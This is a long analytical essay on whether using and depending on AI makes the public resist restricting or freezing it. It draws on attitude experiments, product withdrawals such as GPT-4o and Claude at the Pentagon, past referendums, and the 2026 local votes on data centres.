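If using AI makes people view it more favorably, users' attitudes should improve more than those of similar people who didn't use it. Experiments that measure attitudes more than once have often lacked this comparison group.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some participants used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, some used one that had their answers to a personal questionnaire, and the rest used one that had no information about them. The researchers surveyed participants before the first conversation, after each one and at the end. Changes in how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and in how close they felt to it, came mainly from repeated use and much less from personalisation.

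Everybody in the study used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day or being paid to take part. A longer trial had the same limitation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes four weeks in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, some about personal matters and others about subjects that the researchers assigned or left open. The paper reports shifts in whether people preferred support from AI or from other people, even when they had not chosen to seek it from AI. Both studies were about trusting a chatbot with one's problems, and people can come to do that without changing their minds about what its makers should be allowed to build.

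*Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) did include a control group, and it also asked about policy. In July 2023 the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. They asked what people thought of AI only after the tasks, but because the assignment was random, the two groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same on average.

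People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think AI would benefit people like them and do more good than harm. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. Using ChatGPT did not make them think their own jobs were at greater risk. These results are the clearest evidence that use itself can make people more willing to let AI continue.

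The effect would still be small across a country. If each new user became 10 points less likely to want limits, the 16-point rise in American chatbot use that Pew recorded would reduce support for limits by 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points. The reduction would be twice as large if the whole gap between Annenberg's heavy users and non-users were an effect of use.

The lasting effect may be even smaller. People answered straight after the tasks, which took about half an hour including the survey, and nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted even a week. The tasks also moved people to the left politically and made them more supportive of government training programmes. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about others who might not. They doubt that anyone's basic ideology changed, and think some people may have adjusted their self-description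 to fit the answers they had just given. Their new opinions about AI could be just as temporary.

Every participant already had a ChatGPT account, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of a first encounter. Although only 30% used it weekly, someone who had never seen it might have been more impressed. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) adds that the experiment took place when chatbots were new and few workplaces had adopted them. The researchers expect that more people may come to fear for their jobs as AI improves.

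Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv ran a longer experiment and found no such effect. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes how they hired more than 1,500 workers for online tasks and assigned some to a human manager and others to an algorithm. Having an algorithm as a boss affected workers' satisfaction and performance, but weeks later it had not changed their views on using AI in policing, welfare or education. Expert commentary on AI's likely effects did change their views. Sceptics who read about greater accuracy became more supportive, and people who read about racial bias became less so.

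The two experiments differ in timing, in the kind of AI involved, and in the questions asked. A chatbot that tidies an email is more pleasant than a machine that gives orders, and the workers answered questions about AI in government rather than AI in general. Still, the later study's results are consistent with the parents' experiment, in which information changed opinions about collective rules but barely changed personal demand. If that pattern is general, what people hear about superintelligence will affect their views on it more than how often they use a chatbot.

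### Giving voters shares

The electrician's sums suggested that jobs and savings would matter more than daily use in a vote on a freeze. To test this, researchers would ideally give randomly chosen people shares in AI companies and see how they vote on AI. The closest experiments gave people other assets and measured other political views.

Before the Israeli election of March 2015, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth roughly $50 or $100, and rewarded them for trading actively for up to seven weeks. A comparison group received no assets, and the researchers sent no political messages. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), they report that owning and trading the assets made people roughly four to six percentage points more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process.

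People who traded became more aware of what conflict could do to the economy and less opposed to concessions. Jha and Shayo found no sign that a direct financial incentive explained how they voted, and one ballot could not noticeably raise the value of a $100 portfolio. Following the market had taught them something about the whole country's interests, or at least its economic ones.

In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo (2021) gave people in a national sample in England money to invest over six weeks, and varied what different groups could invest in. Investing in shares moved people modestly to the right on merit, personal responsibility, equality and economic policy. Experience again seems to explain the shift, because investors became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less.

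*Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (2016), by Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, studies Finnish customer-owned companies that converted into listed companies, making their customers shareholders without any decision to start investing. In the affected areas, the right-of-centre vote share rose by roughly two to three points. This evidence is weaker than evidence from random assignment, since those areas may have differed in other respects. But similar conversions that didn't lead to a stock market listing helped the researchers rule out the most obvious other explanation, that people voted differently because they had become richer.

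The amounts in these studies were small, and so were the shifts. A few points can decide an election, but they would not reverse opinion on superintelligence. Even if every American adult received shares and opposition fell six points from the 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll, 58% would still be opposed.

The Israeli result may also be larger than the effect of a typical stake in AI, because Jha and Shayo rewarded their participants for paying attention, while the retired teacher may go a year without looking at her index fund. That could change during a campaign, when AI companies would have a strong incentive to tell her what a freeze might do to the fund.

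### Stakes for every citizen

Some proposals would give the whole public a visible stake. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in their own shares, and landowners would pay a cash tax of 2.5% of their land's value. The fund would distribute the money and shares to every adult citizen. Altman thought this could provide about $13,500 a year for each adult within a decade, and argued that people who owned shares in the country's companies would want the country to do better.

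The American government has since made a smaller start with a 2025 law that offers $1,000 to every American child born from 2025 to 2028, in an account invested in funds that track American shares. Based on Furman's figures, about $250 of each deposit goes into the seven big technology companies. That $250 is unlikely to change any family's vote, but the account statement may be the first some parents have received for a stock investment.

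Payments of the size Altman imagined could be large enough to change the electrician's view of a freeze. Suppose she received $13,500 a year, or $67,500 over the five years that her sums covered. She valued the reduction in risk from a freeze at $10,000. If she expected a freeze to cut her payments by 15%, she would lose about $10,100, enough to turn her against it even if she had no other stake in AI. That calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose participants received the price of a good dinner. A yearly payment also may not influence how people vote, particularly if it comes from the whole economy and they can't tell how much of it depends on AI.

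Owning shares needn't make people more permissive. The Israeli investors moved towards compromise because they came to see conflict as a danger to the economy, and a shareholder who thought superintelligence might wreck the economy, or do something worse, could support restrictions for the same reason. Much would depend on what new shareholders learned from the stock market. Share prices respond within minutes to a proposed restriction on AI companies, but they give little warning of a catastrophe that most investors don't expect. Someone who learned about AI mainly by watching a portfolio would therefore see the financial losses from a freeze far more often than the reasons for it.

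## What happened when products people relied on were taken away

The students who named their price for four weeks without TikTok could turn the money down. Since 2023, governments and companies have several times taken digital products away from people without giving them that choice. These cases show how hard people fight to keep something they rely on, and whether they succeed. All of them are withdrawals, so they are indirect evidence about a freeze.

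### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its systems. The chatbot was four months old, but some Italian programmers complained that it was already an essential part of their day. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

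In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the block as a natural experiment. They followed more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those in Italy with those in Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. People still cite the 50% figure, which sounds like proof of deep dependence.

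The finding rested on one measure, whether a programmer had released a finished version of some software on a given day. Programmers who listed an employer did so on only about 2.4% of days, and the block seemed to lower that by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and neither did the output of programmers who listed no employer.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which adds Spain, raises the sample to more than 36,000 programmers and compares four working days on either side of the block. They found no clear effect on output overall. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers resolved fewer routine problems, while less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to record productive work in the first two business days. One possible reason for the second result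 is that ChatGPT in 2023 often produced code with errors that beginners could not spot.

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the block, found that developers' productivity fell by 8.7% at first. The two results conflict, but neither is close to 50%. Both concern a much weaker chatbot than today's, and a programmer who now hands whole tasks to AI would presumably lose more productivity in a block.

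Many Italians looked for a way around the block on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that on the first working day of the block, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's scale of search interest. The effect faded over the next three days. Use of the hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, was about 9% higher that week. Search data don't measure how many people regained access to ChatGPT, and many employers forbid such tools on work computers.

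People who can get round a block have less reason to campaign against it. Italians could also use Claude, Google's Bard or GitHub's coding assistant, which all stayed available. The episode is therefore weak evidence about political resistance, because people could still get most of what they wanted.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

ChatGPT had run on GPT-4o for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model for most users without warning. Some reacted as if they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression.

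OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Sam Altman promised plenty of notice if the company ever removed the model again. He also admitted that the company had bungled the GPT-5 launch, according to Roytburg (2025) in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

Few people protested. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on the social network X that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days that August. They came from 381 accounts. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model, and 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Posts that described the change as forced on users also tended to talk about rights, though Lai treats this as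 an association, not proof that coercion caused the anger.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the movement for longer and in 38 languages. It counted 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, or about ten per account. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. These percentages are approximate because a smaller OpenAI model categorized the posts.

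On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Posting reached its highest level of the whole period around the retirement. A petition to bring the model back had 21,900 signatures, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026), but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

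ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% of them would be several hundred thousand people, far more than ever posted. The figure also leaves out free users who wanted GPT-4o, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying customers. The company had helped make the group small by changing the default and restricting who could choose another model.

The first protest kept GPT-4o available for six more months. OpenAI also says that the complaints shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more control over tone. The protest probably succeeded because restoring the model cost OpenAI little and the removal had surprised paying customers all at once. By February most of them had spent months using the newer models, and those who still objected were easier to ignore.

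These users wanted OpenAI to keep an existing system running and disliked the more capable one it gave them instead. A freeze on new models in the summer of 2025 would have suited them. Their attachment was a form of dependence on AI, but it gave them no reason to want more advanced AI and some reason to be wary of it.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

Organisations depend on AI too, and the best-documented case is the American armed forces. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model to run on the military's classified networks, where staff used it to analyse intelligence, write software and help plan operations. The Department of Defense wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

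On 27 February 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to "CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally given to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* notes that Hegseth still let Anthropic keep serving the department for up to six months. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military used Claude in the war.

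Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff who were reluctant to give up Claude. Some delayed the switch, and others prepared to return to Claude once the dispute was over. People went back to using Excel spreadsheets for some of the work Claude had done, such as searching large sets of data. The head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

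In March the department's chief information officer signed a memo that allowed exemptions beyond the six months. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* (2026) quotes the memo's test for exemptions, which covered "mission-critical activities" for which "no viable alternative exists". The order was therefore most lenient where the department depended most on Claude, although the memo also gave priority to removing Claude from nuclear and missile-defence systems.

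The Pentagon missed its six-month deadline, which fell in late August. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 11 September officials were still planning to finish moving classified work by October. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's report, reprinted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, adds that people familiar with the matter had seen Claude in use as recently as the week before, including in operations against Iran. The removal took a little over seven months, about five weeks longer than Hegseth had allowed.

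Observers disagree about how much losing Claude hurt the military. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools "are not just plug and play". Shyam Sankar, technology chief of the software company Palantir, said the military had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir runs Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which had Claude built into it, so Sankar was well informed but also had a reason to reassure his customer.

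Hegseth had acted under two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order and one of the designations on 26 March (A&O Shearman, *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues*, 2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic permanently, finding that the government had wanted to punish a critic (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

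Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). So the Pentagon can still exclude Claude, including from its contractors' defence work, while civilian agencies remain free to buy it and have been using it more. The Pentagon's exclusion may not be complete. When CNBC asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, the under secretary Emil Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

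In mid-2026, *AI and Its Discontents*, a Dispatches essay critical of AI, predicted that the administration would have to back down while claiming victory because Claude was so deeply embedded. That was a reasonable guess, but it was wrong. The government cared enough to remove Claude during a war, though its own staff preferred it, and took about half the time the contractor had estimated for certifying a replacement.

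But the Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI. It signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI during the dispute, and nobody proposed that the analysts go back to Excel permanently. In the insurer's choice, C was therefore the cost of changing supplier, which is much smaller than the cost of doing without AI. The case shows that an institution can escape dependence on one company, but it barely tests whether one can escape dependence on AI in general.

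### TikTok and a law without enforcement

TikTok is a better test of mass politics, because by its own count it had 170 million American users when Congress moved against it. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use the app to gather data on Americans or influence what they saw. On 7 March 2024, as a House committee prepared to vote on a bill, TikTok sent users a message urging them to call their representatives. Calls flooded the offices, some of them from schoolchildren. The committee approved the bill 50–0 that day, and the full House passed it 352–65 the following week.

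TikTok prompted its users to call Congress to oppose a bill that would force its sale. Uber had beaten a mayor by mobilizing its users in this way, but the tactic failed against Congress, and several members took the calls as evidence of how easily the app could steer its users. Joe Biden signed the final law on 24 April 2024. It gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app, after which American app stores and hosting companies could no longer carry it.

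The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok shut down in the United States the following evening. It came back about half a day later, after President-elect Trump promised to delay the ban, and displayed a message thanking him. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was under way, but Trump issued a series of orders that put off enforcement for the rest of the year. In January 2026 a new company with mostly American and allied investors took over the American business, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%.

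Millions of dependent users appear to have defeated an act of Congress, and opinion polls seem to support this. The Pew Research Center asked Americans four times whether they would support a government ban.

| When Pew asked | Support a ban | Oppose a ban | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| Autumn 2023 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| Summer 2024 | 32% | 28% | 39% |
| Early 2025 | 34% | 32% | 33% |

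In the later polls, about one in ten TikTok users supported a ban, compared with more than four in ten non-users. Heavy AI users and non-users differed by only 8 points on Annenberg's question, but that question was about regulating AI, not taking it away.

But new users account for little of the fall in support. Pew found that the share of adults using TikTok rose from 33% in 2023 to 37% in 2025. Support for a ban is about 33 points lower among users than non-users, so that rise would lower overall support by about 1.3 points (0.04 × 33), out of a fall of 16. Most of the fall must have come from people whose use of the app had not changed.

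Support for banning TikTok fell by 12 points between March and autumn 2023, before Congress passed the law and before Trump came out against it, so neither event can explain the drop. In March 2023, TikTok's chief executive was testifying to a hostile committee and news outlets were widely covering the supposed danger. As coverage faded, more people moved to "not sure" than to opposition. Support changed little after the shutdown, from 32% the summer before to 34% shortly afterwards.

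Roughly three quarters of people who opposed a TikTok ban told Pew that its threat to free speech was a major reason for their view. People who never use the app can share that concern, and civil liberties groups raised it in court. Among users, concern for free speech is hard to separate from wanting to keep the app, because someone who would miss TikTok has a reason to find the constitutional argument persuasive.

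Party politics probably added to the later decline in support for a ban. Support fell from 60% in 2023 to 39% in 2025 among Republicans, and from 43% to 30% among Democrats. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but by March 2024 he was arguing that a ban would help Facebook, which he called an enemy of the people. That summer he joined TikTok and gained millions of followers. He later said he had a warm spot in his heart for the app and credited it with helping him win young voters. Around the time he changed his position, he had met Jeff Yass, a leading Republican donor whose firm held a large stake in ByteDance, though Trump said they had not discussed TikTok.

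The president, not the users, decided the outcome, and his reasons went beyond theirs. The users' calls to Congress achieved nothing on the day. They still mattered because the app's large audience was valuable to Trump as a candidate, and he wanted to keep it. Most countries have no leader who can decline to enforce a statute for a year, so the outcome may reflect American government as much as dependence.

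### Australia's age limit

In November 2024 Australia's parliament passed a law that bars children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media services, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. Companies that fail to take reasonable steps to enforce the ban face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face none. In January 2026 the regulator announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, roughly two for every Australian aged 10 to 15.

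Nearly all Australian teenagers used social media, and the companies lobbied against the law banning under-16s from having accounts. Both main parties backed it anyway. In a YouGov poll taken as parliament debated the bill, 77% of Australians supported the ban, up from 61% three months earlier. Support grew as the ban came closer, whereas in the United States support for banning TikTok fell.

The people who lost their accounts could not vote, and the adults who decided kept theirs, so the law is weak evidence of whether voters would give up something they use themselves. Some teenagers also got round the age checks, much as Italians had looked for VPNs.

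Parents did have something to lose, though. They buy the phones, and many had let their children join because everyone else's children had. If social media is a collective trap for teenagers, a parent who would never take away a child's phone while classmates kept theirs could still welcome a rule for the whole school. The law also exempted messaging services, online games and tools for education and health, which families might have missed most, so a 14-year-old could still message a parent or hand in homework.

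### Notice, substitutes and who decides

Placed side by side, the cases suggest that warning people matters more than how many of them depend on the product.

| Case | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | None | Block ended within a month, after OpenAI responded |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Company restored it within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Two weeks, after six months as an optional extra | Retirement went ahead |
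| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Six months | Removal finished about five weeks late |
| TikTok in the United States, 2025 | Nine months | President declined to enforce the law |
| Social media for under-16s in Australia, 2025 | About a year | Rule took effect |

Notice gives people time to move to something else, so fewer still object when the product is withdrawn. TikTok's users had nine months' notice but did not need to leave, because a sale would have kept the app running and many expected a rescue. This pattern rests on only six cases, all chosen because they made the news, so it still needs testing. Companies retire products every week with little public attention, and including those cases would make dependence look weaker still.

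Every group that lost a product had a substitute, whether another chatbot, a newer model, a rival supplier or another app. A ban on all chatbots would leave users without one. No country where half of adults use chatbots has tried such a ban. The one user in eight who would turn down $500 to go without AI for a month would probably be the angriest about it.

The loudest people in these cases did not represent most users, let alone most voters. A few thousand accounts sustained the #keep4o campaign, and the callers who jammed congressional phone lines were defending an app that half the country had wanted to ban a year earlier. But a minority can get its way if decision-makers have a reason to listen. OpenAI wanted to keep paying customers, and Trump wanted an audience. Lawmakers in Canberra had the support of 77% of the public, so they could act against the companies' wishes.

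Users would probably resist a freeze less than they resisted any of these withdrawals, unless a company persuaded them that the freeze was a withdrawal, which could easily happen. In March 2024, TikTok told its users that Congress was planning "a total ban", although the bill would have let ByteDance sell the app instead.

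## Votes held after the money was spent or the habit formed

Regulators, companies and a president decided whether people kept the products they relied on. Voters have sometimes made such decisions themselves, after a power station was ready to run or a service had become a habit. If dependence decides votes, we would expect those voters to have kept what they depended on.

Here are nine such votes. The last column gives the main confounder, meaning something other than dependence that could explain the result.

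| Vote | Result | Turnout | What voters stood to lose | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978: start a finished nuclear plant | No, 50.5% | 64% | The plant's future electricity | The chancellor's career |
| Switzerland, 1990: phase out nuclear power | No, 52.9% | 40% | About two fifths of electricity | Cost of replacement power |
| Switzerland, 1990: build no new plants for ten years | Yes, 54.5% | 40% | Plants not yet built | Memory of Chernobyl |
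| Lithuania, 2008: keep a nuclear plant running | Yes, 91.4%, but invalid | 48% | About 70% of electricity | Opponents gained by staying at home |
| Britain, 2016: leave the European Union | Yes, 51.9% | 72% | Easy trade with Europe | Age, education, immigration |
| Switzerland, 2016: close nuclear plants early | No, 54.2% | 45% | About a third of electricity | Threatened compensation claims |
| Switzerland, 2017: ban new nuclear plants | Yes, 58.2% | 43% | Plants nobody planned to build | Other measures in the same law |
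| Colorado, 2018: keep new oil and gas wells far from buildings | No, 55.1% | Just over 60% | Future drilling jobs and taxes | Industry spending |
| Paris, 2023: keep rental scooters | No, 89.0% | 7.5% | The scooters | Hardly anyone voted |

### Nuclear power

Austria's parliament unanimously ordered a nuclear power station, and construction began at Zwentendorf in 1972. The plant cost about 5.2 billion schillings, roughly €1.4 billion in today's money. By November 1978 it was finished and needed only voters' approval to start, but they rejected it by 30,068 votes out of nearly 3.2 million. The plant never operated, and parliament banned nuclear power the following month.

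The construction money was already spent, so voting no meant giving up only the electricity the plant would have produced, which no Austrian household had ever used. The vote therefore tested whether people would let an expensive building go to waste. It is weak evidence of whether they would give up something they used every day.

Even that test is doubtful, because the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he would resign if he lost. That gave supporters of the conservative opposition, many of whom might otherwise have backed nuclear power, a reason to vote no. The plant would have opened if about 15,000 of the no voters, fewer than one in a hundred, had voted yes. Kreisky stayed in office and won a larger majority six months later.

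In October 2008 Lithuanians voted on whether to keep the Ignalina nuclear power plant, which supplied about 70% of their electricity, running until a replacement was ready. When it joined the European Union, Lithuania had promised to close the plant. Over 91% of those who voted said yes to keeping it open, but the referendum failed because fewer than half of registered voters took part, and Ignalina closed at the end of 2009.

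The 91% overstates support, since people who wanted the plant closed could help defeat the proposal by not voting. Counting yes votes as a share of all registered voters avoids that problem, and gives 43% in Lithuania and 31% in Austria. Lithuanians also feared relying on Russia for energy, so habit may not explain the whole difference.

Switzerland has voted several times on both phasing out nuclear power and halting its expansion. In September 1990, Swiss voters rejected a phase-out of their reactors but accepted a ten-year halt on building new ones. Both votes took place on the same day, so a change in public mood can't explain the difference. At least seven in a hundred voters must have supported the halt while opposing the phase-out.

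In May 2003 Swiss voters rejected both a nuclear phase-out, which won about 34%, and a longer halt on building reactors, which won about 42% and would also have put new limits on existing ones. In 2016 and 2017, as in 1990, they rejected an exit but accepted a halt on new reactors. The November 2016 proposal, which won 46%, would have closed reactors after 45 years of operation, shutting three of the five in 2017. Six months later, 58% voted for a law that banned new reactors but let existing ones run for as long as they were safe. The law also supported renewable energy and saving power, so some of its extra votes may have had little to do with reactors.

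These Swiss votes are the closest parallel to the difference between withdrawing AI and freezing it. They fit the electrician's sums, in which a daily user loses far more from a withdrawal than from a freeze. But the Swiss gave up almost nothing with their freeze, because electricity was so cheap that no company was trying to build a reactor. A freeze on AI would stop an industry in the middle of a building boom.

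In 2017, Aargau, the canton with three of the five reactors, was one of only four cantons to reject the law. This suggests that voters' views would change if they stood to lose something from a freeze. The Swiss freeze may be temporary, since the government proposed in 2025 to lift the ban.

### Drilling, scooters and trade

Colorado's Proposition 112 threatened to freeze an oil and gas industry that was still growing. It would have kept new wells at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools and waterways, up from 500 feet for most homes. Existing wells could have kept operating, but the state's regulator estimated that the rule would close about 85% of non-federal land to new drilling. That put well drillers in much the same position as the electrician.

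Weld County, which produces most of Colorado's oil, rejected the proposition by about three to one, while neighbouring Boulder County supported it. Weld is also more Republican, which explains part of the difference. Donald Trump won about 57% of the vote there in 2016, compared with 43% statewide. Opposition to the proposition exceeded Trump's share by about 18 points in Weld and 12 points across Colorado. The 6-point difference between those margins is a rough estimate of the extra opposition where drilling jobs and royalties were concentrated.

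The oil and gas industry's campaign raised about $40 million, some of it for a different measure, while supporters of the proposition had little more than $1 million. Spending may explain the statewide result, as it may for California's Proposition 22, which Uber and Lyft won in 2020 after spending heavily. It explains the gap between Weld and Boulder less well, because both counties saw the same television advertisements. Two years after the vote, Colorado's regulators imposed a 2,000-foot limit with exceptions, so the industry's victory was partly temporary.

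Paris voted to remove its rental scooters, which people used for millions of trips a year. Three companies hired out about 15,000 of them through apps, and many residents disliked finding them on pavements. On the day of the vote, the companies offered free rides to encourage their customers to take part, but only about 11,000 people voted to keep the scooters. The companies removed them by the end of August 2023.

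Individual riders had little at stake and could still hire bicycles or buy their own scooters. Voting also meant going to a polling station on a Sunday, which is harder than pressing a button in Uber's app. About 7% of registered voters turned out to vote against the scooters, so the result is almost no evidence of what most Parisians wanted. It does show that users won't necessarily defend a heavily used service when asked.

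The British vote to leave the European Union is a clear case of people voting against economic ties their regions depended on. Los, McCann, Springford and Thissen (2017) estimated how much of each region's income came from sales to the rest of the EU, including indirect sales through supply chains. Regions that relied more on those sales tended to vote more heavily for Leave. Sunderland, where Nissan's car factory sold more than half its output to the rest of the EU, voted 61% to leave.

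These are averages for whole regions, and car workers may have voted differently from their retired neighbours. The more dependent regions also had fewer graduates, and voters without degrees were much more likely to choose Leave whatever their region exported. Even so, the result counts somewhat against the idea that people who depend on trade will support it. People may not have known how much their area sold to the EU, or they may have cared more about immigration and sovereignty than about losing trade.

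These nine votes are not a random sample. A public usually gets to vote on giving something up only when many people already want to, and writers remember the surprising results. Adding Italy to the table, for example, would make dependence look weaker. In November 1987, eighteen months after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted to repeal three laws that favoured nuclear power, including one that paid towns to host power stations. The government then closed the country's reactors.

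A few exceptions are enough to refute the claim that people who depend on something will always vote to keep it, and Britain is nearly one. But nine votes can't show how much dependence usually matters. Although the Swiss rejected a freeze in 2003, comparing their 1990 and 2017 votes with Colorado's suggests that a freeze is easier to win when nobody is building. If so, voters will probably be reluctant to restrict data centres, which companies are building at record speed.

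### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, the day of the American midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that they favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Other counts include a few more measures but show almost the same result. Across the measures, 77% of voters voted against data-centre development, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

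Most of these measures were closer to a freeze than a withdrawal. Many applied only to large data centres, typically those drawing more than 25 megawatts, about as much power as 20,000 American homes use. Others imposed a pause of a few months. Kansas had one of the strictest, a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

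Ohio had 21 of the measures. In WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), support for restrictions ranges from 53% for a new review of large developments in one township to 87% in the village of Perry. Perry's measure required developers seeking tax incentives to post a bond backing their promises of jobs and tax revenue. Its voters were evidently willing to accept those benefits but didn't trust the companies to deliver them.

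Voters in Piqua, a small city in western Ohio, passed a ban with 67% of the vote. They also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that the commissioners had voted for the project only a year earlier.

Unlike in Paris, low turnout doesn't explain these results. Nearly 4.6 million Ohioans voted, an unusually high number for a midterm election, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. That estimate comes from the winning side, but if it is even roughly right, spending was less effective here than it seems to have been in Colorado.

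Colorado's oil industry had employed people for decades, though, while most of the towns voting in November had few data-centre jobs to protect, so people there were mainly refusing future income. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* cites the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, a business group, which says data centres supported 69,600 jobs in 2025, including construction. That is little more than 1% of the state's employment, and many of those jobs are outside the places that voted.

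The 40 out of 41 figure also overstates national opposition to data centres. Opponents put more than half of the measures on the ballot by collecting signatures, and residents who are happy with a data centre have no reason to start a petition.

Many voters were also worried about electricity bills, water and noise, not just AI. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, nearly 77% of voters backed a ban on data centres, but Angela Huffman, who helped organise the campaign for it, told reporters that she doesn't oppose AI in general. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of online discussion of data centres, notes that earlier research found conditional acceptance more often than simple rejection.

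Global Strategy Group's April 2026 poll, *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally*, found that voters opposed a data centre in their own community by 9 points. When the pollsters described one that ran on clean energy instead of fossil fuels, voters supported it by 31 points. A group that promotes clean energy paid for the poll, so the size of the swing is open to some doubt. Still, people whose objection disappears when the power source changes are probably not trying to stop superintelligence.

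The votes are therefore better evidence that people will turn down local money than that they will refuse more capable AI.

### Two towns that said yes

Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception on 3 November, when residents voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings before the town approved large projects. Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, a Romanian report, puts the town's population at about 940, so the number of voters equalled nearly half the total population, including children.

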